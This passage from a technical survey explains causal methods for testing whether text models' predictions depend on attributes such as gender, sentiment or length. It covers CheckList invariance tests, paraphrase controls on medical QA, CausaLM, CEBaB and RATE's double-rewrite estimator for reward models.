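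A researcher could randomly assign writers to sound pleased or displeased. This removes confounding, so the researcher doesn't need an adjustment set. But the method assumes that people following this instruction write as pleased or displeased customers would.

Even then, each writer produces only one text. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) makes the general point that random assignment identifies the distribution of each potential outcome but not their joint distribution. Researchers can therefore only bound the share of predictions that change. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the tightest possible bounds on the share of people a treatment harms by bounding each subgroup separately. In the example with rates of 0.3, between 0% and 30% of reviews would lose a "helpful" prediction if they became positive.

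Subgroups can narrow such ranges. Suppose half of the reviews are of books, which are always predicted "helpful", and half are of clothing, which are predicted "helpful" 40% of the time, whatever the sentiment. The overall rate of "not helpful" is still 30%. But all book predictions and at least 20% of clothing predictions must be unchanged, which raises the minimum share of unchanged predictions from 40% to 60%.

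An evaluator who has both versions of a review only needs to run the model twice to check whether its prediction changes. A 2015 procedure showed that an experimenter can sometimes sample a counterfactual distribution directly, and *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) studies more generally which distributions allow this. For text, the second version is hard to get. If one person writes both, the first may influence the second, and an editor who writes the second has to guess what the original writer would have written.

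*Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows how a reasonable guess about a counterfactual can be wrong. Suppose 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. Sarcastic reviewers use a positive tone when they dislike a product and a neutral tone when they like it. Half of each group like the product, so 10% of positive-tone reviews come from sarcastic people who disliked it. An editor who reverses the sentiment of a positive-tone review will assume that the writer was pleased and produce a negative version, but a sarcastic reviewer who had liked the product would have written a neutral one.

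A model could therefore give both reviews the same prediction in every pair made from positive-tone reviews and still change its prediction for 10% of those writers. Pairs made from neutral-tone reviews would reveal the problem, but only 5% of reviews have that tone. Mouli and colleagues recommend that editors consider every likely sentiment behind a text, not only the most likely one.

Language models can easily write the counterfactual version of a text, but they too learned mostly from observational text, which rarely contains both versions. For this reason, Cotta and Maddison, whose method relies on such rewriting, call the ability to generate the counterfactual text their strongest assumption.

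Data from several environments, such as reviews from different websites, may reveal more than data from one. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that observational data and two suitable additional environments determine every counterfactual value. The result assumes that the causal relations contain no loops and are the same in every environment. The second assumption would fail if customers knew that one site deletes complaints and therefore expressed the same displeasure differently there. The proof also goes through the variables one by one in causal order, but a review does not come divided into such variables.

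In *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024) try to recover counterfactuals from unpaired text. They assume that two hidden variables, content and style, generate each text. Some earlier results required content and style to be independent, which is doubtful because people call food "tasty" and films "thrilling" to express the same approval. Others needed twice as many domains as hidden components.

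Yan and colleagues replace these requirements with assumptions about how content and style produce text. The function that maps them to text must be smooth and invertible, each component of style must influence less of the text than each component of content, and neither influence may lie wholly inside the other. Under these assumptions, they prove that content and style can be recovered, so that one can change the style and keep the content.

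The resulting system performed well at rewriting text in another style on four datasets. This is evidence that the rewrites are good, but not that any particular writer would have produced them. Sarcasm also violates the invertibility assumption. If a customer who liked the product and one who did not can write the same positive-tone review, no function of the text can recover the sentiment behind it.

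## Stress tests that edit the input

Evaluators often create the missing counterfactual text themselves. They pick an attribute that should not matter, such as the city a customer mentions, and write an edit rule, such as "replace the city with another from this list". They then run the model on the original and edited versions of many texts and report the flip rate. Because the test compares the model's answers with each other, nobody has to label the texts.

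### The invariance tests in CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made this practice part of a general testing method called CheckList. The method adapts metamorphic testing from software engineering, which checks whether related inputs give suitably related outputs when the correct output for an input is unknown. An invariance test applies an edit that should preserve the label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional test checks for a particular kind of change. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

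In late 2019 they tested the sentiment analysis services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They also tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, both of which they had trained on film reviews. The inputs were tweets to airlines. The table gives the percentage of tweets on which each model failed.

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
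| Swap a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Swap a neutral word | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Add a random link or username | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Add a typo | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

A failure here means the predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. This rule excludes small movements near the boundary between two labels, but it also excludes larger ones that leave the label the same, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.75 when "Sharon" becomes "Erin".

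One failure on a genuine counterfactual pair is enough to disprove invariance, but the failure rate is harder to generalize because it depends on the tweets and the list of cities. Passing is weaker evidence than failing. All three commercial services labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral, whichever group the sentence named, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this shows only that the services are not unfair enough to fail such simple tests, not that they are fair. BERT failed, predicting "negative" when the word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian" and "positive" when it was "Asian" or "straight".

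When an edit should change the answer, the evaluator has to compare error rates. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a reading-comprehension model passages like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the passage said the woman was not a doctor and the man was, the model wrongly chose the woman 3.2% of the time.

Microsoft's service failed more often when the testers changed neutral words, such as "the" to "our", than when they swapped locations or names. The 7.0% failure rate for locations is therefore little reason to think that the service treats locations specially.

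### What an edit changes besides the attribute

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) show in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* how the wording of an edit can distort a test. They inserted racial adjectives into template sentences, changing a neutral definition of "a cartoonist" into one of "a Black cartoonist" or "a White cartoonist". Most of the sentiment classifiers they trained mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones more often when the sentences mentioned White people than on average across the groups.

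This looks like a bias against White people, but Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect the models may instead be reacting to unusual phrasing. American writers tend to mention race mainly when a person is not White, so "White cartoonist" is an unusual phrase. The reported error rates alone cannot separate the two explanations.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with treatments that come in several versions. According to *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, an exposure has a stable effect on a person only if the effect is the same however the person came to be exposed. For example, exercise and liposuction can both lower body mass index but may affect mortality differently, in which case a lower body mass index has no single effect on mortality.

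A prompt can convey that a patient is female with "female", "28F", "she" or a first name, and a model may respond differently to each. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy, Goldberg and Wallace therefore call every such edit a compound treatment, because it changes both the attribute and the words that express it. We can know exactly which words changed without knowing how much of the change in the model's response is due to the attribute.

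They consider three ways to handle this, drawing on VanderWeele and Hernán's *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2013). An analyst can specify the treatment more narrowly, show that its effect is the same across versions, or find conditions under which an average over versions is meaningful. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects to requiring narrow specification because states such as obesity, hypertension and male gender could no longer count as causes. The objection is weaker for text models, since an evaluator can easily specify an edit such as replacing "28F" with "28M" and run it on thousands of prompts. However, the conclusion concerns that edit and may not hold for other ways of conveying gender.

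### Paraphrase as a control

*Compared to What?* takes the third approach, using a harmless rewording as the baseline. The researchers took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and left out those in which gender matters clinically. They swapped all the gendered words in each question and, separately, had GPT-5.2 reword one randomly chosen sentence.

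| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

Both models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning developers trained them on its outputs. For the smaller one, the gender swap changed about 137 answers and the paraphrase about 130, a difference that chance could easily produce. An evaluator who had run only the gender swap might have reported that the model was biased in about one case in seven.

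The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit does. In a separate experiment, Llama 3.1 8B advised on whether patients could manage their condition at home. Rewording 5% of the tokens changed 6% of its answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. The researchers therefore told GPT-5.2 to change the same share of tokens as the edit, and gave it up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. In one 58-token question from a 28-year-old woman whose arms ached after she sneezed, the gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning "somewhat intense" into "fairly intense".

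The test then compares the two changes question by question. For question i, let p_i be the original prompt, p_i' the prompt with the gender swapped and p_i'' the paraphrase. The difference is

Δ_i = d(p_i, p_i') − d(p_i, p_i''),

where d measures how far apart the model's answer probabilities are for two prompts. The researchers use a one-sided t-test to check whether the average Δ is above zero by more than chance would explain.

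One choice for d is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). If P and Q are the two sets of answer probabilities and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ_k P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ_k Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k)).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the answer distributions P and Q is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the JSD is about 0.02, but the answer stays the same, so the flip rate does not change.

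Here is the test with invented numbers for six questions.

| Question | JSD after gender swap | JSD after paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The differences have a standard deviation of about 0.031, so the standard error of their average is 0.031/√6 ≈ 0.013. This gives t = 0.01/0.013 ≈ 0.8, well below the 2.0 needed for significance at the 5% level with six questions. Pairing matters because some questions, such as question 3, are so close that any edit can change the answer. Without pairing, the standard error would be more than three times as large.

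The result also depends on the number of questions. If the same pattern of differences held for 60 questions, t would be about 2.7, above the 1.7 needed for significance. A non-significant result from a small test is therefore weak evidence that the attribute has no effect of its own.

*Compared to What?* compares several metrics, which are sensitive to different things:

| Metric | What it measures | What it can miss |
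|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of answers that change | Shifts in probability that leave the answer the same |
| JSD | Size of the shift in each question's answer probabilities | The direction of the shift |
| Mutual information | How well the answers before the edit predict those after it | Most changes, if nearly all answers are the same |
| Regression coefficient | Average shift in a stated direction | Shifts that cancel out |

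In simulations, Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) detected moderate effects that flip rate and mutual information nearly always missed. But JSD requires the probabilities of the possible answers. Some companies do not reveal these probabilities, and they mean little for open-ended responses.

The researchers also checked that their method could find an obvious effect. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient was male, and the gender swap changed 87% of the answers, 84 percentage points more than the paraphrase did. Adding a year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer, had a significant effect on only one of five metrics, and barely (p = 0.046).

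### A second look at MedPerturb

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) reported in *The MedPerturb Dataset* that gender and writing style affect language models' medical advice more than they affect clinicians' advice. They had Llama 3 8B edit patient descriptions by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", or adding colourful language such as "wow" and "really". Four language models and 36 medical students then said whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed resources such as lab tests. Mutual information between the answers before and after an edit was higher for the students, and they concluded from this that clinicians' decisions were more stable.

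Mutual information is a poor basis for that comparison because it also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that says "yes" for the same 99 of 100 patients before and after an edit never changes an answer, but its mutual information is only 0.056 (using natural logarithms). Students who say "yes" for half of the patients and change 10% of their answers, equally in both directions, would score 0.37. The models in the study did give lopsided answers, almost never recommending managing at home and almost always recommending further resources.

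*Compared to What?* repeated the gender and style experiments on 100 patient descriptions with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. It compared four edits with a paraphrase control across three questions, five metrics and both models, for a total of 120 tests. The researchers required p < 0.05/12 for each test to correct for multiple testing. Only five tests were significant, all for colourful language with the 8B model. On the question about managing at home, that edit changed the answer 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. None of the 60 tests of gender edits was significant.

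The paraphrases closely matched the size of the gender edits, with 196 of 200 within half a percentage point of the target, so the comparison was fair, although 100 descriptions may be too few to detect a small effect. The style edits were harder to match because the hedging and colourful-language edits typically rewrote more than half of a description. Many of their paraphrases changed less text than the edit did, which should make it easier for the edit to show a larger effect. Hedging still didn't have a larger effect than its paraphrases, but the colourful-language result may be partly due to the mismatch. The researchers doubt that the mismatch explains the effect, since half of those paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target.

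As a control, they also added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." to each description. Unlike the gender edits, the style edits often had significantly larger effects than this sentence, probably because they changed far more text.

### A gender effect that rarely changes the answer

The same method did find gender bias in Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of online biographies. The researchers took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked two Qwen3 models to name the person's profession. Changing the person's gender in a biography should not change the answer.

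For the larger model, the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, or about 31 biographies. An evaluator might call that negligible. The regression gave a clearer result. It models the change in the log-odds of "professor" as

Δ_i = β·d_i + noise,

where d_i is +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes them male. The estimate of β was about −0.5, and chance could not plausibly explain it. For a biography the model considered a toss-up, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. Few biographies were toss-ups, since the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20. The bias would matter more in a task where the model was often unsure, or where someone used its scores to rank people.

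This result raises a doubt about another finding in *Compared to What?*. DiscrimEval is a set of scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. When the researchers changed the person from white to Black in 70 scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" rose by 1.00 on average. But neither the effect of this change nor that of any of 13 other demographic changes differed significantly from the effect of a paraphrase.

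Those tests measured only the size of the shifts, or how often answers changed, and not the direction of the shifts. Suppose changing the race raises the log-odds by 1 in every scenario, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half. The shifts are equally large, so a test based on size would find little or no difference, but only the change of race consistently favours one group. The null result therefore does not rule out a consistent bias. The researchers had the log-odds for both kinds of edit, and comparing the average signed shifts would have been more informative.

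### What the control can excuse

Suppose a model's diagnosis changes when "he" becomes "she", and also when "somewhat" becomes "fairly". Neither edit should matter, so the model fails both tests. The second failure, on the paraphrase control, gives the evaluator a reason to doubt that gender explains the first, but the patient still gets a different diagnosis. The first failure also counts if the gender edit is a compound treatment. A model that is invariant to gender gives the same answer however the prompt conveys gender, so a change under any one valid version of the edit is a violation, whichever part of the edit caused it.

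The researchers also asked Llama 3.1 70B each question ten times about the same description and ten times about the version with the gender swapped. On two of the three medical questions, the answers differed more than repeated sampling could explain, but the paraphrase tests showed no significant gender effect on those questions. Swapping the gender did change the model's behaviour, but gender may not have been the reason.

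The paraphrase control can make a worse model look better. On MedQA, the smaller DeepSeek model changed twice as many answers after a gender swap as the larger one, but only the larger model's gender effect was significantly greater than its paraphrase effect. A developer could pass this test by making a model more erratic, since paraphrases would then change more of its answers too.

Some of the changes in a model's output after a paraphrase may also be correct. A reworded symptom can sound more or less serious, and *Compared to What?* acknowledges that no rewording of a medical description is guaranteed to keep its meaning. If the paraphrases changed the meaning, a gender effect would have to be larger to stand out, so the test could miss real effects.

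The comparison is still useful to a developer deciding what to fix. If paraphrases change as many answers as gender swaps do, training on gender-swapped pairs would address only a small part of the problem, and the developer should first make the model less sensitive to wording in general. If the gender effect consistently runs in one direction, as in Bias-in-Bios, it needs its own remedy. For a hospital choosing between the two DeepSeek models, the 7.5-point difference in how often gender swaps change the answer matters more than the 1.4-point gap between gender swaps and paraphrases in the larger model, unless the additional changes in that model consistently harm patients of one sex. The hospital would have to look at which diagnoses changed to find out.

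## Estimating an attribute's effect without true counterfactuals

Swapping "28F" for "28M" produces two prompts that differ in a known way. No comparable edit exists for attributes such as sentiment, helpfulness or length. Researchers have therefore developed methods to estimate how much such an attribute affects a model's output when the counterfactual text is missing or only approximate. Most of these methods estimate the average effect over many texts.

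### The average effect and its versions

Let Z be 1 for texts that have the attribute and 0 for texts that lack it, and let f(X) be a number the model outputs, such as a reward model's score. The average treatment effect is

ATE = E[f(X(1)) − f(X(0))].

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, also use two versions that cover only some of the texts:

- ATT, the effect on the treated, is the same average among texts that have the attribute (Z = 1).
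- ATU, the effect on the untreated, is the same average among texts that lack it (Z = 0).

Suppose a quarter of the answers in a dataset are long. Shortening a long answer would lower its score by 1 point, and lengthening a short one would raise its score by 0.2. The average effect of length is then 1 for the long answers (the ATT), 0.2 for the short answers (the ATU) and 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4 for all answers (the ATE). The ATU is the relevant effect for a developer who worries that the reward model encourages padding, because padding lengthens short answers.

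The obvious estimate is the mean score of texts with the attribute minus the mean score of texts without it. That difference equals

ATT + (E[f(X(0)) | Z = 1] − E[f(X(0)) | Z = 0]).

The part in brackets is the gap that would remain between the two groups if no text had the attribute. Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment but subtracts 2 points from any review with typos, and 10% of positive reviews and 50% of negative reviews contain typos. Positive reviews lose 0.2 points on average and negative ones lose 1 point. Comparing group means therefore gives an estimated sentiment effect of 0.8, although the true effect is zero.

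### Removing a concept from the representation

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, change the model's representation of a text (the list of numbers that BERT computes before a classifier makes its prediction) and leave the text alone. They continue BERT's training with the objective

L = L_language + L_control − λ L_concept.

L_language is BERT's usual loss for predicting hidden words and whether one sentence follows another. L_concept is the loss of a small classifier trained to detect the studied concept from the representation. Because of the minus sign, training changes BERT so that this classifier does badly. L_control is the loss for predicting a confounding concept, which BERT should continue to represent. In political commentary, for example, a writer's adjectives depend on which politician the article discusses. To estimate the effect of adjectives on a sentiment classifier,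 an analyst would train BERT to stop representing adjectives but keep representing the politician.

The researchers then train one classifier on the original representation and another on the altered one, and compare their predictions on the same texts. They measure the attribute's effect on the prediction for each text by adding up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. For example, a change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) gives an effect of 0.6.

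To check the estimates, they built datasets for which they could write counterfactuals by rule. They deleted all the adjectives from reviews and swapped names and pronouns in 33,738 template sentences about people's moods. The table compares the effect measured with these counterfactuals to three estimates. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Joshi and colleagues used in their experiments, repeatedly deletes directions from the representation without protecting confounding concepts.

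| Concept and training data | Measured effect | CausaLM | Group means | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, natural reviews | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | not tested |
| Gender, unrelated to mood | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Race, unrelated to mood | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| Race, correlated with mood | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

CausaLM came closest in every row, but the group-means figures make confounding look more harmful than it is. The measured effect is the average of each text's absolute change, while the group-means baseline averages the predictions first, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. Deleting adjectives probably makes positive reviews look less positive and negative ones less negative, so the baseline could be near zero even without confounding.

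CausaLM also assumes that the two classifiers differ only because BERT forgot the concept. Separately trained classifiers usually disagree a little anyway, and these disagreements don't cancel out when CausaLM averages absolute differences. This may be why CausaLM estimated an effect of 0.046 for race when the measured effect was 0.014.

### Restaurant reviews with human-written counterfactuals

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses counterfactuals written by paid crowdworkers, which are less crude than those made by deleting adjectives by rule. The workers started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. They edited each review to make its comments on one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive or negative, or to remove them, and to keep the rest as it was. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Excellent lobster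 and decor, and friendly waiter". This produced 15,089 texts including the originals. Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched what the editor had been asked to write.

The pairs let us compare how the same edit changes a model's predictions and human ratings. Changing the sentiment about food from negative to positive raised human ratings by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT classifier's predictions by 1.90. The same change for service raised human ratings by 0.98 and BERT's predictions by 1.42, so service affected BERT's predictions more than it affected the human ratings.

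Abraham and colleagues used the benchmark to grade explanation methods, including CausaLM and INLP. For each pair, they measured the distance between the actual change in BERT's class probabilities and the change the method predicted, so a method could not do well by being right only on average.

A simple baseline beat nearly all the methods. To estimate how BERT's prediction would change if the waiter had been friendly, it uses a real review, written about another meal, that praises the food, ambiance and service and does not mention noise. The estimate is the difference between BERT's predictions for the two reviews. INLP tied with the baseline on one of the three distance measures.

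The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, which used a classifier's labels for all four aspects and knew which change to predict. CausaLM had neither the labels nor that information. It can also only estimate the effect of removing a concept, so it has no good way to predict the effect of turning a rude waiter into a friendly one. Still, the result gives reason for caution about CausaLM's earlier success, which came on datasets that its developers had built around removing or swapping concepts.

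*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes a later method tested on the same benchmark. The method trains a second model to imitate the model under study on both actual and approximate counterfactual texts, with an added token that names the concept's new value. An analyst has to train a new imitator for each model.

### When the text determines the attribute

Sometimes an analyst has only observational data and can't produce new texts or collect new responses. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask whether writing politely gets a faster reply. Polite and rude writers tend to write about different things, so the analyst needs to adjust for the content of the message. The analyst might adjust for the whole text to include every confounder, but the text also reveals whether the writer was polite. No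 single text is both polite and rude, so positivity, which Gui and Veitch call overlap, fails.

Their solution is to adjust for two numbers per message, Q₀ and Q₁, the predicted outcomes if the message were rude and if it were polite. A complaint about a mortgage might have a 60% chance of a prompt reply if rude and 80% if polite. A polite complaint and a rude one can share these two numbers, so you can't tell from the numbers which one is polite. The numbers still contain the information about the subject that matters for the reply. Overlap seemed to be violated only because of details that reveal politeness, and the adjustment doesn't need those details.

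In practice, the analyst trains a language model with separate outputs for Q₀ and Q₁, then estimates g, the probability that a message with those two numbers is polite. With Z = 1 for polite messages, Y for the actual outcome and p for the share of polite messages, the estimate is the average over all messages of

Z(Y − Q₀)/p − g(1 − Z)(Y − Q₀)/(p(1 − g)).

The first term is how much better polite messages did than the model predicted they would have done if rude. The second term uses rude messages to correct errors in that prediction, giving more weight to those that resemble polite ones. If the model underestimates the reply rate of every rude message by 10 percentage points, the first term is 10 points too high and the second subtracts those 10 points. Because of this correction, the confidence intervals are valid in large samples if the language model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4),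 where n is the number of messages. This is slower than the n^(−1/2) rate needed for an estimate that relies on the predictions alone.

Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect. Across eight settings, the method's average error ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for predictions alone, and the method had the smaller error in seven of the eight. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of simulations, though the intervals from predictions alone almost never contained it.

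They then studied consumer complaints about financial companies. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than rude ones to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, the estimated effect of politeness was a 20-point increase (confidence interval 17 to 23). The change of sign shows that comparing group means may be misleading, but nobody knows the true effect, and the simulations suggest that the interval is too narrow.

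The method also assumes that the text contains every common cause of politeness and response, that readers perceive politeness as the writer intended, and that any given content could appear in both polite and rude messages. The first assumption would fail if, for example, companies answered long-standing customers faster and those customers were politer without mentioning their history. The quantity the method estimates is also narrower than the full effect, because it covers only polite messages and leaves out any effect that politeness has through content it shares with other causes, such as the amount of detail.

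### Edits and matches from language models

An analyst can run a model on any text, so the main task is to produce a good counterfactual. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, ask a language model to write it. The analyst draws a causal graph and turns it into a prompt that names the concept to change and the confounding concepts to hold fixed. The prompt may also name features that the change should be free to affect, such as length if enthusiasm makes reviews longer.

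Generating an edit for every text is slow, so Gat and colleagues also developed a matching method that is up to 1,000 times faster. They use ChatGPT's edits to train a smaller model to place a review close to edits that change only the chosen concept, and further from edits that change something else. At test time, the model finds the closest existing review that has the new value of the concept.

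The comparison of methods on CEBaB covers 24 concept changes and five sentiment models. The table gives each method's average distance from the effect measured with human-written counterfactuals, so lower is better.

| Source of the counterfactual | One per review | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
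| ChatGPT with instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| CEBaB's matching baseline | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Edits did much better than matches, probably because an edited review keeps its writer's style and its other details. When the researchers added the human-written counterfactuals to the pool of candidates, the learned matching's error fell to 0.09, so its main problem was that the original pool rarely contained a good match. T5 may have slightly outperformed ChatGPT partly because it was better at imitating CEBaB's crowdworkers, whose edits serve as the truth in this test.

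Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if, whenever it ranks one change above another, the first really has the larger average effect. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, assuming that the model's expected prediction for the approximation equals its expected prediction under the real intervention. They also prove that an unobserved confounder can reverse the ranking given by any method that uses only observed data. The assumption about approximations fails if the language model that writes them makes other changes, such as correcting spelling.

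### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) is designed for this problem. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text and "change *nothing* else", but it nearly always corrected typos as well. A reward model scored one film review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", at −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review so that it no longer started with a vowel, the opening became "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the difference comes from the corrected typos.

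When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. Like the paraphrase control in *Compared to What?*, the second rewrite accounts for changes that rewriting itself causes.

Reber and colleagues turn this into an algorithm:

1. For each text with Z = 1, rewrite it to Z = 0, rewrite the result back to Z = 1, and subtract the score of the first rewrite from the score of the second.
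2. For each text with Z = 0, rewrite it to Z = 1, rewrite the result back to Z = 0, and subtract the score of the second rewrite from the score of the first.
3. Average the differences from step 1 to estimate the ATT and those from step 2 to estimate the ATU. The average of all the differences estimates the ATE.

The original text's score never enters the calculation. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

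Theorem 4.1 states conditions under which these estimates are right. It divides a text's features into the attribute Z, features V that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and features ξ that it may change, such as typos. There are two main assumptions:

- Same errors in both directions: the ξ of a rewritten text comes from one fixed distribution, whether the rewrite adds the attribute or removes it.
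- Additivity: the score is a sum, f = a(Z, V) + b(ξ), so the effect of typos does not depend on the attribute or the topic.

For a text with Z = 1, the expected score of the second rewrite is a(1, V) + E[b(ξ)], and the first's is a(0, V) + E[b(ξ)]. The two E[b(ξ)] terms are equal by the assumption about errors, so the difference in expected scores is a(1, V) − a(0, V). By additivity, this is also the effect on the original text, whatever typos it had. The same argument works for texts with Z = 0. If the scores are also bounded, and the texts are independent draws from a population that includes both values of Z, the three estimates are unbiased and their estimation errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

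The assumption about errors also means that ξ in the rewrite can't depend on ξ in the text GPT-4o received. Suppose every rewrite cuts a tenth of the words. A 100-word answer becomes 90 words after one rewrite and 81 after two, so the two rewrites differ in length and the error does not cancel. Reber and colleagues present the theorem as proof that imperfect rewrites can sometimes give a correct estimate, and do not claim that real rewrites meet the conditions exactly.

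Additivity can also fail without showing in the scores. Suppose two invented reward models score a positive review with typos. The additive model starts at 5, adds 1 for a positive review and subtracts 2 for typos. The other model scores clean reviews the same way, but subtracts 2 for typos in a positive review and only 1 in a negative one. Both models give this review a 4.

| | Additive model | Model with an interaction |
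|---|---|---|
| Original (positive, typos) | 4 | 4 |
| First rewrite (negative, no typos) | 5 | 5 |
| Second rewrite (positive, no typos) | 6 | 6 |
| True counterfactual (negative, typos) | 3 | 4 |
| True effect of positive sentiment | 1 | 0 |
| Estimate from a single rewrite | −1 | −1 |
| RATE's estimate | 1 | 1 |

With the additive model, the typo correction cancels and RATE gives the true effect, while the single rewrite gives the wrong sign. With the interaction, RATE gives an effect of 1 when the true effect is zero, because it measures the effect of sentiment on GPT-4o's clean version of the review. The two models give identical scores to the evaluator's three texts, so no analysis of those scores could tell the models apart. The evaluator could check for this interaction by putting the same typos back into both rewrites and scoring them again.

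### How RATE performed

Reber and colleagues repeated the vowel test on a large scale. They added typos only to the film reviews that started with a vowel and varied the share of misspelled words. Whether a review starts with a vowel should hardly matter to a reward model, so the true effect should be close to zero. Group means and single rewrites gave increasingly negative estimates as typos increased, while RATE's stayed near zero.

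Another test of RATE estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should also be small. Each sample contained about 9,000 film reviews. Across samples, the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. The difference in mean score between long and short reviews changed sharply as length became more correlated with positive sentiment. Estimates from single rewrites were close to zero but drifted downwards as the correlation grew, while RATE's estimates did not drift.

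These tests are good evidence that RATE removes the influence of correlations in the evaluation data, but weaker evidence for additivity. The vowel test used an attribute that should have no effect with or without typos, so the attribute and the typos could hardly interact.

On real reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than group means did, and larger effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias", the widely reported tendency of reward models to favour long answers, may be mainly an artifact of comparing group means. Long answers often differ from short ones in other ways that a reward model might reasonably favour. One model they tested had been developed partly to reduce another model's length bias. By RATE's estimates, it had improved less than group means suggested, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

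This finding can't be checked against ground truth, and it depends on what GPT-4o adds when asked to make an answer longer and change nothing else. If GPT-4o adds padding, RATE measures the effect of padding. Padding might not change a reward model's score, even if the model scores answers higher when additional examples make them longer. The finding is therefore a good reason to distrust group means as evidence of length bias, which matters to developers who train reward models to ignore length, but it doesn't show that the bias is absent.

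Some attributes also don't apply to every text. One answer in Reber and colleagues' data asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes so they were "perfectly square". After two rewrites for sentiment, the clothes were "frustratingly square". The researchers looked for such cases by reading samples and used only datasets where the attribute consistently made sense. They acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is still subjective.

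### Opposite effects that cancel

A nonzero true average effect rules out invariance, but an average effect of zero does not establish it, as the exclusive-or classifier showed. The same problem affects the ATT and the ATU. Suppose making an answer long raises a reward model's score by 2 points when the user asks for an explanation and lowers it by 2 points when the user asks a yes-or-no question. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, the ATE is zero, although length changes every score by 2 points. The ATT and ATU are also zero if each kind of prompt has the same share of long answers, so even an estimator with no error would give zero for all three averages.

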